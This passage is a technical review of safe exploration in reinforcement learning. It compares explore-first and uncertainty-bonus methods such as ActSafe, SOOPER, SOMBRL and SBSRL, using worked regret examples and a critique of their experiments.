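Exploring too little can lead to a permanent mistake. A robot that has wrongly settled on the aisle never corrects this choice, so the loss grows for as long as it runs. Exploring too much adds only a bounded loss, because the loss stops growing once the robot stops exploring. In this example, stopping one trip too early causes as much loss as exploring for about 628 trips.

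Exploration is worthwhile only if enough trips remain after the robot finds C. If C needed more than 625 runs of B, a robot with 1,000 trips would do better to keep to the aisle on every trip. If C did not exist, all the exploration would be wasted. A robot with n\* = 100 would lose 30 compared with A, while one with λ = 10 would run B on all 1,000 trips and lose 300.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand that ten runs are enough. Suppose the engineer thinks that 10, 30 and 100 are equally likely.

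| Setting | Regret if C needs 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n\* = 10 | 8 | 503 | 503 | 338 |
| n\* = 30 | 24 | 24 | 509 | 186 |
| n\* = 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| λ = 3.1 | 12 | 24 | 80 | 39 |
| Stop once C is certified | 8 | 24 | 80 | 37 |

The longest of the three fixed lengths works best. The bonus robot does better still because it includes C's reward in its comparison as soon as C is certified, while a robot with a fixed exploration length keeps exploring until that length is over. An explore-first robot could close the gap with a rule for when to stop exploring.

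Unlike n\*, λ depends on the reward scale. To reach the tenth run of B, λ must exceed 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95. Doubling all the rewards would raise this threshold to 1.9, while the right n\* would still be 10. But λ is less sensitive than n\* to how much data the robot needs. If C needed 40 runs instead of 10, n\* would have to quadruple, but the smallest adequate λ would only double.

### When more data only improves the odds

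In the example, the robot either certifies C or it does not. In other problems, each extra trial just makes a wrong choice less likely. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) gives a bound for two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, with noise no more spread out than a normal distribution of variance 1. The agent tries each option m times and then commits to the one with the higher observed average. Its expected regret over N rounds is at most

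mΔ + (N − 2m) Δ e^(−mΔ²/4).

The first term is the loss from trying the worse option m times. The second is the loss from choosing it for all remaining rounds, multiplied by an upper bound on the probability of that choice. The agent chooses wrongly only if its estimate of the difference, which again has variance 2/m, is off by at least Δ. This happens with probability at most e^(−mΔ²/4).

With N = 10,000 and Δ = 0.2, the bound gives the following.

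| Trials of each option, m | Loss while exploring | Limit on the loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 721 | 741 |
| 461 | 92 | 18 | 110 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The asymmetry is milder than in the three-policy example because an agent that explores too little may still choose well by luck. The asymmetry grows with the length of the run. With N = 100,000, the bound is 7,363 for m = 100 but still 400 for m = 2,000.

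The best m depends on the gap, which the agent does not know. If the true gap is 0.1, m = 461 gives a regret bound of 333, compared with 158 for the best m. If the gap is 0.4, the bounds are 184 and 70.

The bound also overestimates the risk of stopping early. If the rewards are normally distributed, the chance of a wrong choice after 100 trials of each option is about 8%, compared with 37% under the bound. The expected regret is then about 174, rather than the 741 calculated from the bound. The best m is near 280, with an expected regret of about 73. Using m = 461 from the formula raises this modestly, to about 94.

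### SOOPER's sweep of the bonus weight

SOOPER's planner chooses the policy that maximises the discounted sum of

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand)‖σ‖

under the model's mean prediction, with an early end to the trip wherever the prior policy would take over. The λ_explore part compensates for errors in the predicted reward, and the λ_expand part encourages the agent to reduce its uncertainty about cost. Both multiply the same σ, so only their sum matters and an engineer has a single number to tune.

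Wendl and colleagues varied the bonus weight λ in CartpoleSwingup, a simulated task in which a cart must swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. They found that a single value gave the lowest average regret per episode. With smaller values the agent explored too little to expand its safe set, and with larger values it explored too much and collected less reward over the run. Average regret depended less on λ when there were more episodes, which they connect with their theorem on sublinear regret.

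The three-policy example suggests that this last finding holds mainly for weights that are too large. At λ = 10, average regret falls from 0.125 per trip over 1,000 trips to 0.0125 over 10,000, but at λ = 0.9 it stays at 0.5. A longer run therefore makes a large λ less risky to choose, but it doesn't help when λ is too small for the agent to certify the best policy. The sweep covers one task with a fairly simple machine, and the best value there is a poor guide for tasks with other rewards.

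### The weights that the theory prescribes

The regret theorem for SOOPER uses the weights

λ_explore = 6R̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m_s)β/√ρ

λ_expand = 3 · [L_r + R̄L_f γ/((1 − γ)√ρ)] · L/(1 − γ) · M · (2 + λ_p)²λ_p/δ_c.

As before, L is the largest distance between two allowed actions, M is the change-of-measure constant, λ_p is the penalty for uncertain costs, and δ_c is the spare budget. The other symbols from SOOPER's formula for λ_p also keep their meanings. R̄ is the larger of the maximum reward in a step and a bound on the kernel. L_r and L_f are upper bounds on how fast the reward and the next state, respectively, can change with the action.

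In the earlier examples, λ_p was 5,940 and M was about 3.5 million. If we keep those settings and set δ_c to 0.05 and the remaining constants to 1, λ_explore is 35,640 and λ_expand is about 10²⁵. Since γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. A difference of 10⁻²³ in summed uncertainty would therefore outweigh all the reward from the task, and the robot would keep exploring for any realistic lifetime.

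Besides size, another reason to tune λ by experiment is that the formula needs quantities nobody knows at the start. Both δ_c and the density limit inside M are properties of the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find. Engineers rarely know the limits L_r and L_f for a real machine, and a neural-network ensemble has no proven β.

The formulas can still suggest how λ should change when another parameter changes. For large λ_p, the prescribed λ_expand grows as λ_p³, so doubling the penalty multiplies the bonus weight by about eight. A more pessimistic agent hands over to its prior sooner, so it sees less of what lies beyond that point and needs a stronger incentive to explore.

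In a separate sweep on the same cart task, Wendl and colleagues varied λ_p. At larger values, the agent consistently met the budget and earned only slightly less reward than at smaller values. Neither sweep varied λ and λ_p together, so the predicted link between them remains untested. It still makes sense to set λ_p first, because it affects safety, and to repeat the search for λ whenever λ_p changes.

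### Rules for when to stop

An explore-first method can avoid a fixed n\* by checking whether further exploration could still be worthwhile. The basic version of Wachi and Sui's algorithm makes the rover narrow every expander's safety band, even around places it would have no reason to visit. Their early-stopping rule, ES², accounts for the reward.

After each measurement, the rover solves a hypothetical planning problem in which it may enter any place that could still be safe. It assigns uncertified places the highest reward that is still plausible and certified places the lowest. Exploration ends when the best plan from every certified place leads to another certified place. These assumptions favour leaving the certified region as much as the data allow, so a rover that would still stay there has nothing to gain from enlarging it.

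Suppose rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, and the rover stands at the edge of its certified region beside an uncertified ridge. If it turns back, it earns at least 0.3 on each of three steps and at least 0.6 on every step after that, worth about 5.2 in total. If the ridge could yield 0.9 per step, moving there could be worth 9, so the rover keeps exploring. Once nearby measurements show that the ridge yields at most 0.5 per step, moving there is worth at most 5, and this part of the check favours stopping, without the rover having to establish whether the ridge is safe.

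Wachi and Sui prove that a rover using ES² is still near-optimal on all but the steps it takes before it stops exploring safety. The permitted shortfall from optimal includes a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of those steps, so stopping earlier loosens the guarantee.

They also offer a variant, P-ES², that weights each place by the probability that it is safe. In the imaginary problem, every move carries a risk of getting stuck forever in a state with no reward. If the ridge could give a reward of 0.9 per step and is 90% likely to be safe, P-ES² values it at about 4.3 and stops exploring, while ES² would continue. The calculation applies the 10% risk at every step, although ground that proves safe stays safe. The ridge is worth 9 if it is safe, so applying the risk only once would give 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. P-ES² can therefore stop too early, and it has no guarantee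 of near-optimal reward.

Wachi and Sui tested both rules on a 40 × 30 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 25° counted as unsafe. They generated the rewards at random and compared each method with an agent that knew the terrain and the rewards from the start.

| Method | Share of the informed agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Expands the safe region and ignores reward | 0.34 |
| Explores fully, then seeks reward | 0.49 |
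| Seeks reward from the start | 0.59 |
| Explores first, stops by ES² | 0.78 |
| Explores first, stops by P-ES² | 0.81 |

No method took an unsafe action. Exploring first did worse than seeking reward from the start when it lacked a good stopping rule, but much better when it had one. In a companion test on artificial terrain, the reward-seeking method sometimes got stuck with an inferior policy because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. Both tests use a finite grid and moves with known results, so the imaginary problem is easy to solve. For a robot with continuous speeds and unknown dynamics, the same check would require searching over policies and plausible models after every episode.

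ES² also needs to know which rewards matter. A robot that explores before anyone has chosen its task must use a rule based on the model alone. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, give such a rule for problems with finitely many states and actions and no safety constraint. Their algorithm, RF-Express, works backwards from the last step of an episode and computes an uncertainty score W for each state and action. After n visits, W is

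15T²b/n + (1 + 1/T) × (the expected score at the next step),

capped at T, the number of steps. The factor b grows slowly with n and sets the confidence level. In every episode the agent takes the actions with the highest scores. It stops when 3e√W + W at the starting state falls to ε/2, where e is about 2.718. With high probability, it can then plan to within ε of the best policy for any reward function.

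The rule adapts to the data, but it uses the loose constants from its proof. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, W must fall to about 0.0037, which would require the agent to try each action in the starting state about 4 billion times. An engineer who wanted a usable rule would have to replace the constant 15 with a much smaller number, and choosing that number amounts to tuning the exploration length again.

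A reward-seeking method can also have a stopping rule. Ménard and colleagues describe a second algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, that always runs the policy with the highest optimistic value. After each episode, it computes an upper bound on the gap in value between the best policy and the one it would run next, and it stops once that bound is at most ε. For small ε, this takes on the order of T³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the chance of failure. The episode count for RF-Express has an extra term that grows with S², because its exploration must work for every possible reward.

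The certificate is worth having because the alternative, drawing one of the past policies at random, gives a good policy only on average. Guaranteeing that the drawn policy is good with probability 1 − δ requires the average regret to fall to about δε. Average regret shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes needed contains the factor 1/δ² instead of log(1/δ). For δ = 0.05, these factors are 400 and about 3.

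### Weights that adjust themselves

Bonus methods can adapt λ during training. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy and compares how much information the current policy and the copy would gather. It raises λ when the current policy would gather less than the copy and lowers it when the current policy would gather more. SOMBRL, also by Sukhija and colleagues, weights the bonus automatically too. Automatic weighting removes most of the dependence on the reward scale. If all the rewards double, the agent becomes greedier, gathers less information and raises λ in response.

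Neither method has a safety constraint, and the adjustment does not account for how much data the agent needs to certify a better policy. If the warehouse robot had neglected the yard for a long time, the slow copy would neglect it too, and nothing would raise λ. SOOPER's regret theorem also does not cover a weight chosen this way.

Letting the bonus weight grow is a simpler way to prevent permanent under-exploration. In SOOPER's formulas, λ grows with β, which increases as episodes accumulate. If we multiply the bonus in the three-policy example by √(log n), where n is the number of the current trip, B's bonus grows while the robot runs other policies, so the robot always returns to B eventually. It runs B for the tenth time once log n exceeds 0.9/λ².

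| λ | Trip on which the robot certifies C |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 278 |
| 0.3 | 22,027 |
| 0.2 | about 6 billion |

With λ = 0.4, the robot loses about 142 over 1,000 trips instead of about 500. But the delay grows steeply as λ falls, so a growing weight helps only if λ was already nearly large enough. At λ = 0.2, the mistake is permanent in practice, even though a theorem about infinitely many trips would still hold.

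### How quickly a bonus should fade

A bonus based on σ falls as the agent learns, roughly as 1/√n after n visits, so it needs no hand-set schedule. This rate matches the error in an average of n noisy measurements, and most exploration bonuses use it. Ménard and colleagues show that a bonus proportional to 1/n is better for exploration without a reward. Since this bonus drops faster after each visit, the agent tends to try other places before returning.

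The advantage comes from how errors add up over an episode. If the agent has visited the situation at each of T steps n times, its error in the dynamics at each step is about 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. An error at one step can affect up to T of the remaining reward, so each step contributes up to T/√n and the whole episode up to T²/√n.

But the total reward of an episode can vary by only about T, so the variances contributed by the separate steps add up to at most T². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the total error to T multiplied by the square root of the sum of 1/n over the steps, which is T^(3/2)/√n. To reach an error of ε, the agent needs n = T³/ε² visits instead of T⁴/ε². For 20-step episodes, this is one-twentieth as many visits. The bonus has the form 1/n because the agent has to make the sum of these 1/n terms small.

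How fast the bonus fades also affects tuning. If the bonus on B in the three-policy example were λ/(k + 1), the smallest adequate weight would be just above 3. A robot with ten times that weight would run B 37 times and lose about 30. With the square-root bonus, a robot with ten times the smallest adequate weight would run B 140 times and lose 112. However, the weight on a fast-fading bonus is easier to set too low. If C needed 40 runs of B instead of 10, the smallest adequate weight would rise from 3 to 12, while for the square-root bonus it would rise from 0.95 to 1.9.

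ActSafe and SOOPER both use σ in their bonuses. The nearest equivalent of a 1/n bonus would be σ². The proof by Ménard and colleagues covers finite problems without a safety constraint, so it does not show that switching to σ² would help either algorithm.

### A bonus that mistakes noise for ignorance

The claim that the loss from too much exploration is bounded depends on the bonus fading. Some intrinsic rewards never fade where outcomes are random, because they are based on the size of the agent's prediction errors. Suppose part of the yard is wet, and stopping distances there vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. After 100 stops the robot knows the average distance to within about 0.05 metres, but its next prediction will still typically be wrong by about half a metre. A bonus for prediction error would therefore keep sending it back to the wet area. Researchers call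 this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that watches random static on a screen forever.

In the three-policy example, suppose noise keeps B's bonus at 0.5λ however often the robot runs B. If λ is above 1.6, B scores more than 1. The robot then certifies C after ten trips but never uses it, so over-exploration, like under-exploration, causes a permanent loss, here 0.8 on every trip.

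An explore-first robot with a fixed n\* is partly protected because its exploration phase ends on schedule. But if it spends that phase on the wet patch, it may finish without enough data for the gap. A stopping rule that waits for prediction errors to shrink would be worse, because the phase would never end.

The remedy is to reward only epistemic uncertainty. A Gaussian process with fixed settings does this automatically, because its σ depends on where the robot has measured and not on the values it observed. In SOOPER's ensemble, each network predicts a probability distribution, and σ measures only the disagreement between networks. If five networks all predict an average stopping distance close to 0.8 metres with a spread of 0.5, σ is small despite the noise.

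Noise still slows learning. After n stops, the uncertainty about an average is about the noise divided by √n, so reaching 0.01 metres takes about 100 stops if the noise is 0.1 metres and 2,500 if it is 0.5. A correct bonus will therefore keep the robot on the noisier wet patch longer than on the dry floor. The extra stops are useful only if the robot has to drive there.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks with random disturbances added to every action. The largest disturbances were ±0.25 on controls that run from −1 to 1, and the prior policies had been trained without disturbances. SOOPER stayed within budget and its final performance did not drop. This is some evidence that the ensemble can distinguish noise from uncertainty due to lack of data, but the disturbance had the same distribution everywhere, so no place was noisier than another. A simulated floor with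 a single wet patch would be a harder test, because a bonus that mistakenly rewarded noise could keep the agent at the patch.

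## What the experiments show

A fair test of the two approaches would run ActSafe and SOOPER on the same tasks with the same prior knowledge and count the reward from the first episode. Wendl and colleagues did not compare SOOPER with ActSafe. As and colleagues, writing before SOOPER existed, compared ActSafe with a simple bonus method, but on only one task. The remaining experiments compare each algorithm with other methods. Both papers present most of their results as charts and give few numbers in the text.

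### Ten episodes with a Gaussian process

Yarden As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two small control problems, with a Gaussian process as the dynamics model. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a rod upright. In Cartpole, a cart has to do the same by moving back and forth along a track. The agent explored for ten episodes, then received the task reward and planned with the model it had learned.

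In Pendulum, the safety cost was the amount by which the rod's angular speed exceeded 6. The budget was zero, so a single step above that speed was a violation. In Cartpole, the cart incurred a cost whenever it was more than 0.5 from the centre of the track, and the budget was 0.75 per episode.

ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. A version without pessimism, which planned with only the mean prediction μ, did incur cost, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that seeks uncertainty with no safety constraint. Both ended with higher reward than ActSafe, and As and colleagues attribute the difference to ActSafe's pessimism.

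All three agents explored first, so this experiment shows the value of pessimism for safety but not whether exploring first is better than using a bonus. The theory also calls for searching every plausible model for the highest cost, whereas the planner simulated several random trajectories, took the one with the highest cost, and added a large penalty if that cost exceeded the budget. With 20 trajectories, for example, it would miss an outcome that has a 5% chance in each 36% of the time.

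### Learning from camera images

The larger experiments used Safety-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among hazards. The agent saw only camera images. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25, and each training run lasted 5 million steps. As and colleagues ran the main experiment ten times, each with a different random seed, and regularly estimated the current policy's reward and cost from 50 episodes.

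They compared ActSafe with three methods:

- LAMBDA, an earlier method by As, Krause and others, which learns a model but does not deliberately expand the safe set;
- BSRP-Lag, a more recent model-based method;
- CPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a dynamics model.

ActSafe violated the constraint much less than any of the other methods. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe, and BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both on reward and safety. Results with Doggo, a more complex robot, were similar, though LAMBDA's lead in reward was larger.

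Exploring first did not produce a higher final reward than LAMBDA, which sought reward from the start. However, LAMBDA exceeded the budget, and a policy that does so can earn more than the best allowed policy. LAMBDA's higher reward may therefore come from its violations.

ActSafe's optimiser, which has little to do with exploration, also helps explain its safety advantage. The optimiser uses a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. A bonus method could use the same barrier. When As and colleagues replaced the optimiser with the one from LAMBDA, ActSafe no longer met the constraint throughout learning, even after the same warm-up.

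In a small additional demonstration by As and colleagues, a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles. The robot already had a robust walking policy, so the agent only had to steer it. With ActSafe, the humanoid hit poles or fell much less often than with OPAX, and it earned competitive reward.

### Sparse rewards and the OPTIMISTIC baseline

In the standard Safety-Gym tasks, the robot earns a small reward for each step towards its goal. As and colleagues made three of these tasks harder by removing most of that guidance. In the new version of PressButton, for instance, the robot earns nothing until it is within 0.1 of the button. ActSafe did far better than a greedy agent on all three tasks, and exceeded the cost budget only in the task of driving to a goal.

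A greedy agent gets almost no signal to guide it until it finds the reward by chance, so its failure shows that these tasks need directed exploration. An intrinsic-reward bonus would also provide directed exploration.

The experiment closest to a direct comparison uses CartpoleSwingupSparse, a task from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning benchmark (RWRL). The agent receives reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, and it is penalized for large actions. Each episode has 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 100. ActSafe explored for its first million steps (1,000 episodes). The experiment compared it with GREEDY, which maximized only the task reward; UNIFORM, which explored with random actions; and OPTIMISTIC, which added a bonus for model uncertainty to the task reward. Only ActSafe and OPTIMISTIC found non-trivial policies, and ActSafe's was better.

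This result favours exploring first, but it depends on how large OPTIMISTIC's bonus was. As and colleagues describe the baseline in a single clause, which doesn't give the bonus weight λ or mention tuning. The action penalty makes this weight especially important. Suppose that swinging the pole incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step and visits states with an uncertainty of 0.1, while staying still incurs no penalty. The agent will then swing the pole only if λ is above 2. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 0.05, λ must be above 4. With a weight of 3, the agent would stop exploring, possibly before it had reached the reward. ActSafe avoids this problem because it ignores the action penalty while it explores. A larger weight for OPTIMISTIC might have removed some or all of ActSafe's advantage.

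As and colleagues also judge the methods by the policies they find, and don't report the total reward collected during the runs. If the runs lasted 5 million steps, as in Safety-Gym, ActSafe had 4,000 episodes left after exploring. If it had earned nothing until then, it would have needed to average 25% more reward per remaining episode than OPTIMISTIC averaged over the whole run to collect the same total. ActSafe may well have done so, since OPTIMISTIC also earns little at first on a sparse task. The experiment therefore supports a claim about simple regret but doesn't show which method has lower cumulative regret.

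In a further test on the same task, OPAX failed to learn the dynamics well enough in 1 million steps of exploration, but it recovered an optimal policy after 1.25 million. The length of exploration can therefore matter a lot, as one missing trip did in the earlier example with three policies.

ActSafe needed only 1 million steps, and As and colleagues attribute this to the safety constraint. OPAX could explore states far from the centre of the track, whereas ActSafe had to stay in a smaller region and so reached the rewarding states sooner. The constraint helped because the reward was in the middle of the safe region. If the best route ran along the edge of the region, as the warehouse robot's route between the racks does, the constraint would be more likely to slow the agent down.

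### SOOPER and its prior policies

Wendl and colleagues tested whether SOOPER could improve on a cautious policy without exceeding the budget. They trained the prior policies under one set of dynamics and let SOOPER continue under another. The five simulated tasks included a walker, a humanoid and a race car. For the race car, only the second set of dynamics included the interaction between tyres and ground.

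They estimated reward and cost from batches of 128 trajectories and used five seeds per experiment. The table summarises the main results.

| Experiment | Source of the prior policy | Compared with | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | A simulator with different dynamics | SAILR, CRPO, Primal-Dual, Log Barriers | Within budget on all five, with reward at least equal to that of every rival that also met the budget |
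| Cart and pole, from images | The same task with different dynamics | Its own prior | Within budget, with near-optimal reward |
| Navigation among hazards | 2 million recorded transitions | SAILR, CRPO, Primal-Dual | Within budget, with the highest reward |
| Real race car | A simulator | Its own prior | Within budget, with about twice the prior's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 transitions from the real car | Its own prior | Within budget, with near-optimal reward |

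SAILR is the most relevant baseline because it is also designed for safe exploration. It switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. CRPO and Primal-Dual are general methods for solving CMDPs and don't guarantee safety during training, so their violations are unsurprising. Log Barriers uses the same kind of penalty as ActSafe's optimiser.

Every method started from the same prior, so the prior cannot explain SOOPER's lead. The results make a good case for SOOPER as a safe learner, but none of the methods it was compared with has a pure exploration phase. The experiments therefore don't test SOOPER's main claimed advantage over earlier work, which is that it loses less reward during learning than an explore-first method would.

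The race car is the most realistic test, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. Hitting a tyre adds a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy. SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward while keeping the reported cost within budget. Wendl and colleagues describe no comparison with another method on the real car, so a greedy learner with the same handover rule might have improved as much.

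Five runs are also too few to estimate the rate of rare failures well. Even if all five stayed within budget, the true chance of a violation per run could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If all 25 runs on the simulated tasks stayed within budget, pooling them would lower that limit only to 11%. For the car, Wendl and colleagues plot averages over seeds, which can be within budget even if one run went over.

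### Which parts of SOOPER matter

SOOPER combines a prior policy, an uncertainty bonus, a handover rule and simulated trips that end at the handover. Wendl and colleagues changed several of these parts separately.

SafeCRPO, a variant of SOOPER, keeps the handover rule but replaces the planner with CRPO. The agent remained safe, but it learned more slowly and reached a lower reward on all the tasks. This suggests that safety comes mainly from the handover rule, while SOOPER's higher reward comes from its planner.

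Another variant did not end simulated trips at the handover, and its costs stayed high on the cart task and the simulated race car. When simulated trips did end there, both the costs and the number of handovers fell during training. Without these early endings, the agent plans as if it could always finish its own route, so it has no incentive to choose a route on which it would keep control.

The two variants that started from scratch failed on the smaller goal, which showed that the prior policy also helped the agent learn. In the same test, a SAILR agent that started from the trained prior but used a hand-written braking policy as its backup met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A backup that only stops the robot keeps it safe but doesn't help it reach the goal.

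In a separate navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from each of three priors that differed in caution and initial reward. This is encouraging for engineers who have only a very cautious policy. The experiment does not test the regret theorem's prediction about the prior's randomness.

These variants do not isolate the effect of the bonus. The sweep of λ on the cart task provides the direct evidence for it, with an intermediate weight giving the lowest average regret. The bonus may matter less on tasks where the reward already leads the agent towards informative states. SOOPER's other results do not show how much of its lead would remain at λ = 0.

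### The bonus without a safety constraint

Sukhija and colleagues provide better evidence about the bonus itself. They compared existing model-based algorithms with and without SOMBRL's bonus, and they report medians over five seeds.

With Gaussian-process models, SOMBRL outperformed both greedy planning and the optimistic method with imaginary controls on Pendulum and MountainCar (in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill). With neural networks that received positions and speeds as input, it did best on every plotted task. It also succeeded on the sparse-reward versions of MountainCar and Cartpole, where the greedy agents failed.

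The advantage was smaller when the agent learned from images. For these experiments, Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, a widely used algorithm that learns a model from video. On most tasks, Dreamer performed about equally with and without the bonus. The bonus clearly helped in Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards in which plain Dreamer scored nothing, and in a task that required spinning an object with a finger. When they added a penalty for large actions, plain Dreamer failed on two tasks that the version with the bonus could still learn.

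On two other tasks, Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, plain Dreamer learned faster. Sukhija and colleagues think a smaller λ would have been enough there. They had started λ at the same value on every task and let a rule adjust it automatically, but this did not remove the problem of choosing λ.

Computing the bonus added only about four minutes of training time per 100,000 steps, raising it from 9.6 to 13.7 minutes for the algorithm without images and from 42 to 46 minutes for Dreamer.

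Sukhija and colleagues' experiments, in which a remote-controlled car had to drift into a parking space, show most clearly when a bonus is useful. In simulation, the bonus made little difference when the reward guided the car from far away. As they narrowed the zone in which the car earned reward, the greedy agent did worse and the bonus agent outperformed it. On the real car, with a narrow zone, the bonus agent learned the manoeuvre within 20 episodes. The greedy agent succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay where it was. If the bonus agent succeeded in all five of its runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 42 times.

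SOMBRL handled both sparse rewards and costly actions with an exploration bonus, which makes it less likely that either explains the result of the OPTIMISTIC comparison. However, SOMBRL had no safety constraint, so its agent could go directly to states with high bonuses. A safe agent must first certify a policy that goes there.

The schedule used on the real car also makes the two approaches harder to tell apart. Sukhija and colleagues found that it worked best to lower the bonus weight λ linearly from 0.5 to 0 by the tenth episode, after which the agent optimized only the task reward. An engineer who copies this schedule has to choose an exploration length as well as a bonus weight.

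### Exploration as a constraint

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that pure exploration may sacrifice reward early on, while bonus methods are often sensitive to their settings and can explore too much or exploit too soon. Their algorithm, SBSRL, maximises the task reward while requiring that each trajectory be expected to yield enough information.

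In the warehouse, the summed uncertainty was 0.3 for a trip down the aisle and 1.3 for fast turns in the yard. If the robot must gather at least 0.5 per trip, it has to go to the yard. But if its most rewarding certified route included enough fast turns to yield 0.6, it could drive that route and ignore exploration. Unlike λ, the threshold does not have to change when the rewards double. Someone still has to choose it, and a threshold that is too high would make the robot explore for longer than necessary.

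SBSRL also checks safety differently. It draws M random models of the dynamics and requires the policy to stay within a tightened budget under every one of them. The argument is that, with enough samples, at least one will be close to the true dynamics. For a robot with m_s state variables, it is sufficient that

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−m_s(B²/2 + φ))).

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, B limits the complexity of the difference between the true dynamics and the initial model, and φ grows as the closeness requirement becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05, four state variables and B = φ = 1, about 1,200 samples are enough. With B = 2, the number rises to about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice.

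The SBSRL paper tests the method with Gaussian-process models, with neural-network ensembles on Safety-Gym and RWRL tasks, and on a real robot. It reports safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on the robot. This suggests that a practical safe learner needs neither a separate exploration phase nor an exploration bonus. SBSRL's optimality guarantee is still a bound on simple regret, as in explore-first methods. For a Matérn kernel, the guarantee requires the same smoothness as ActSafe's theorem, ν > m.

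### Results that cannot be lined up

ActSafe and SOOPER both use Safety-Gym and a cart-and-pole task from RWRL, but their experiments differ in nearly everything else, so their results are hard to compare directly.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | A warm-up of 200,000 unpenalised steps, or training in a simulator | A cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data |
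| What the agent sees in the larger tests | Camera images | Mostly positions and speeds |
| How it enforces safety | An optimiser with a barrier and pessimistic costs | Handover to the prior policy |
| Task rewards | Dense and sparse | Mostly dense |
| Reward lost during learning | No total given | Average regret, in the sweep of λ |

The choice of rewards tends to favour each paper's own method. When rewards are sparse, ActSafe loses little by ignoring them during its initial exploration phase. SOOPER pursues the task from the start, so it benefits from dense rewards and a good prior, which give it useful guidance at every step. Higher scores for SOOPER on a cart task could be due to the prior, the reward or the kind of observation as easily as to the exploration strategy.

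The papers also come from overlapping groups, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich is an author of all four. Sukhija worked on ActSafe and SOMBRL, and As on ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL. Several of the baselines, including LAMBDA and OPAX, also have authors from these groups. People who built a baseline are likely to run it properly. But the same researchers chose the tasks, the settings and most of the comparisons, and a method tuned by its inventors often does less well when others run it. Replication by an unconnected laboratory would add more confidence than another result from the same groups.

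A cleaner comparison could use SOOPER alone, since it becomes an explore-first method if its planner uses a very large λ for the first n\* episodes and λ = 0 afterwards. A researcher could compare that schedule with a constant positive λ and with λ = 0 throughout, keeping the prior, model, handover rule and tasks the same. The comparison should cover both dense-reward and sparse-reward tasks, give each schedule the same number of tuning runs, and report the total reward from the first episode onward as well as the final policy's reward.

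Five seeds would be too few to compare how often two schedules find a good policy. If one schedule found a good policy in 90% of runs and the other in 60%, the researcher would need about 30 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
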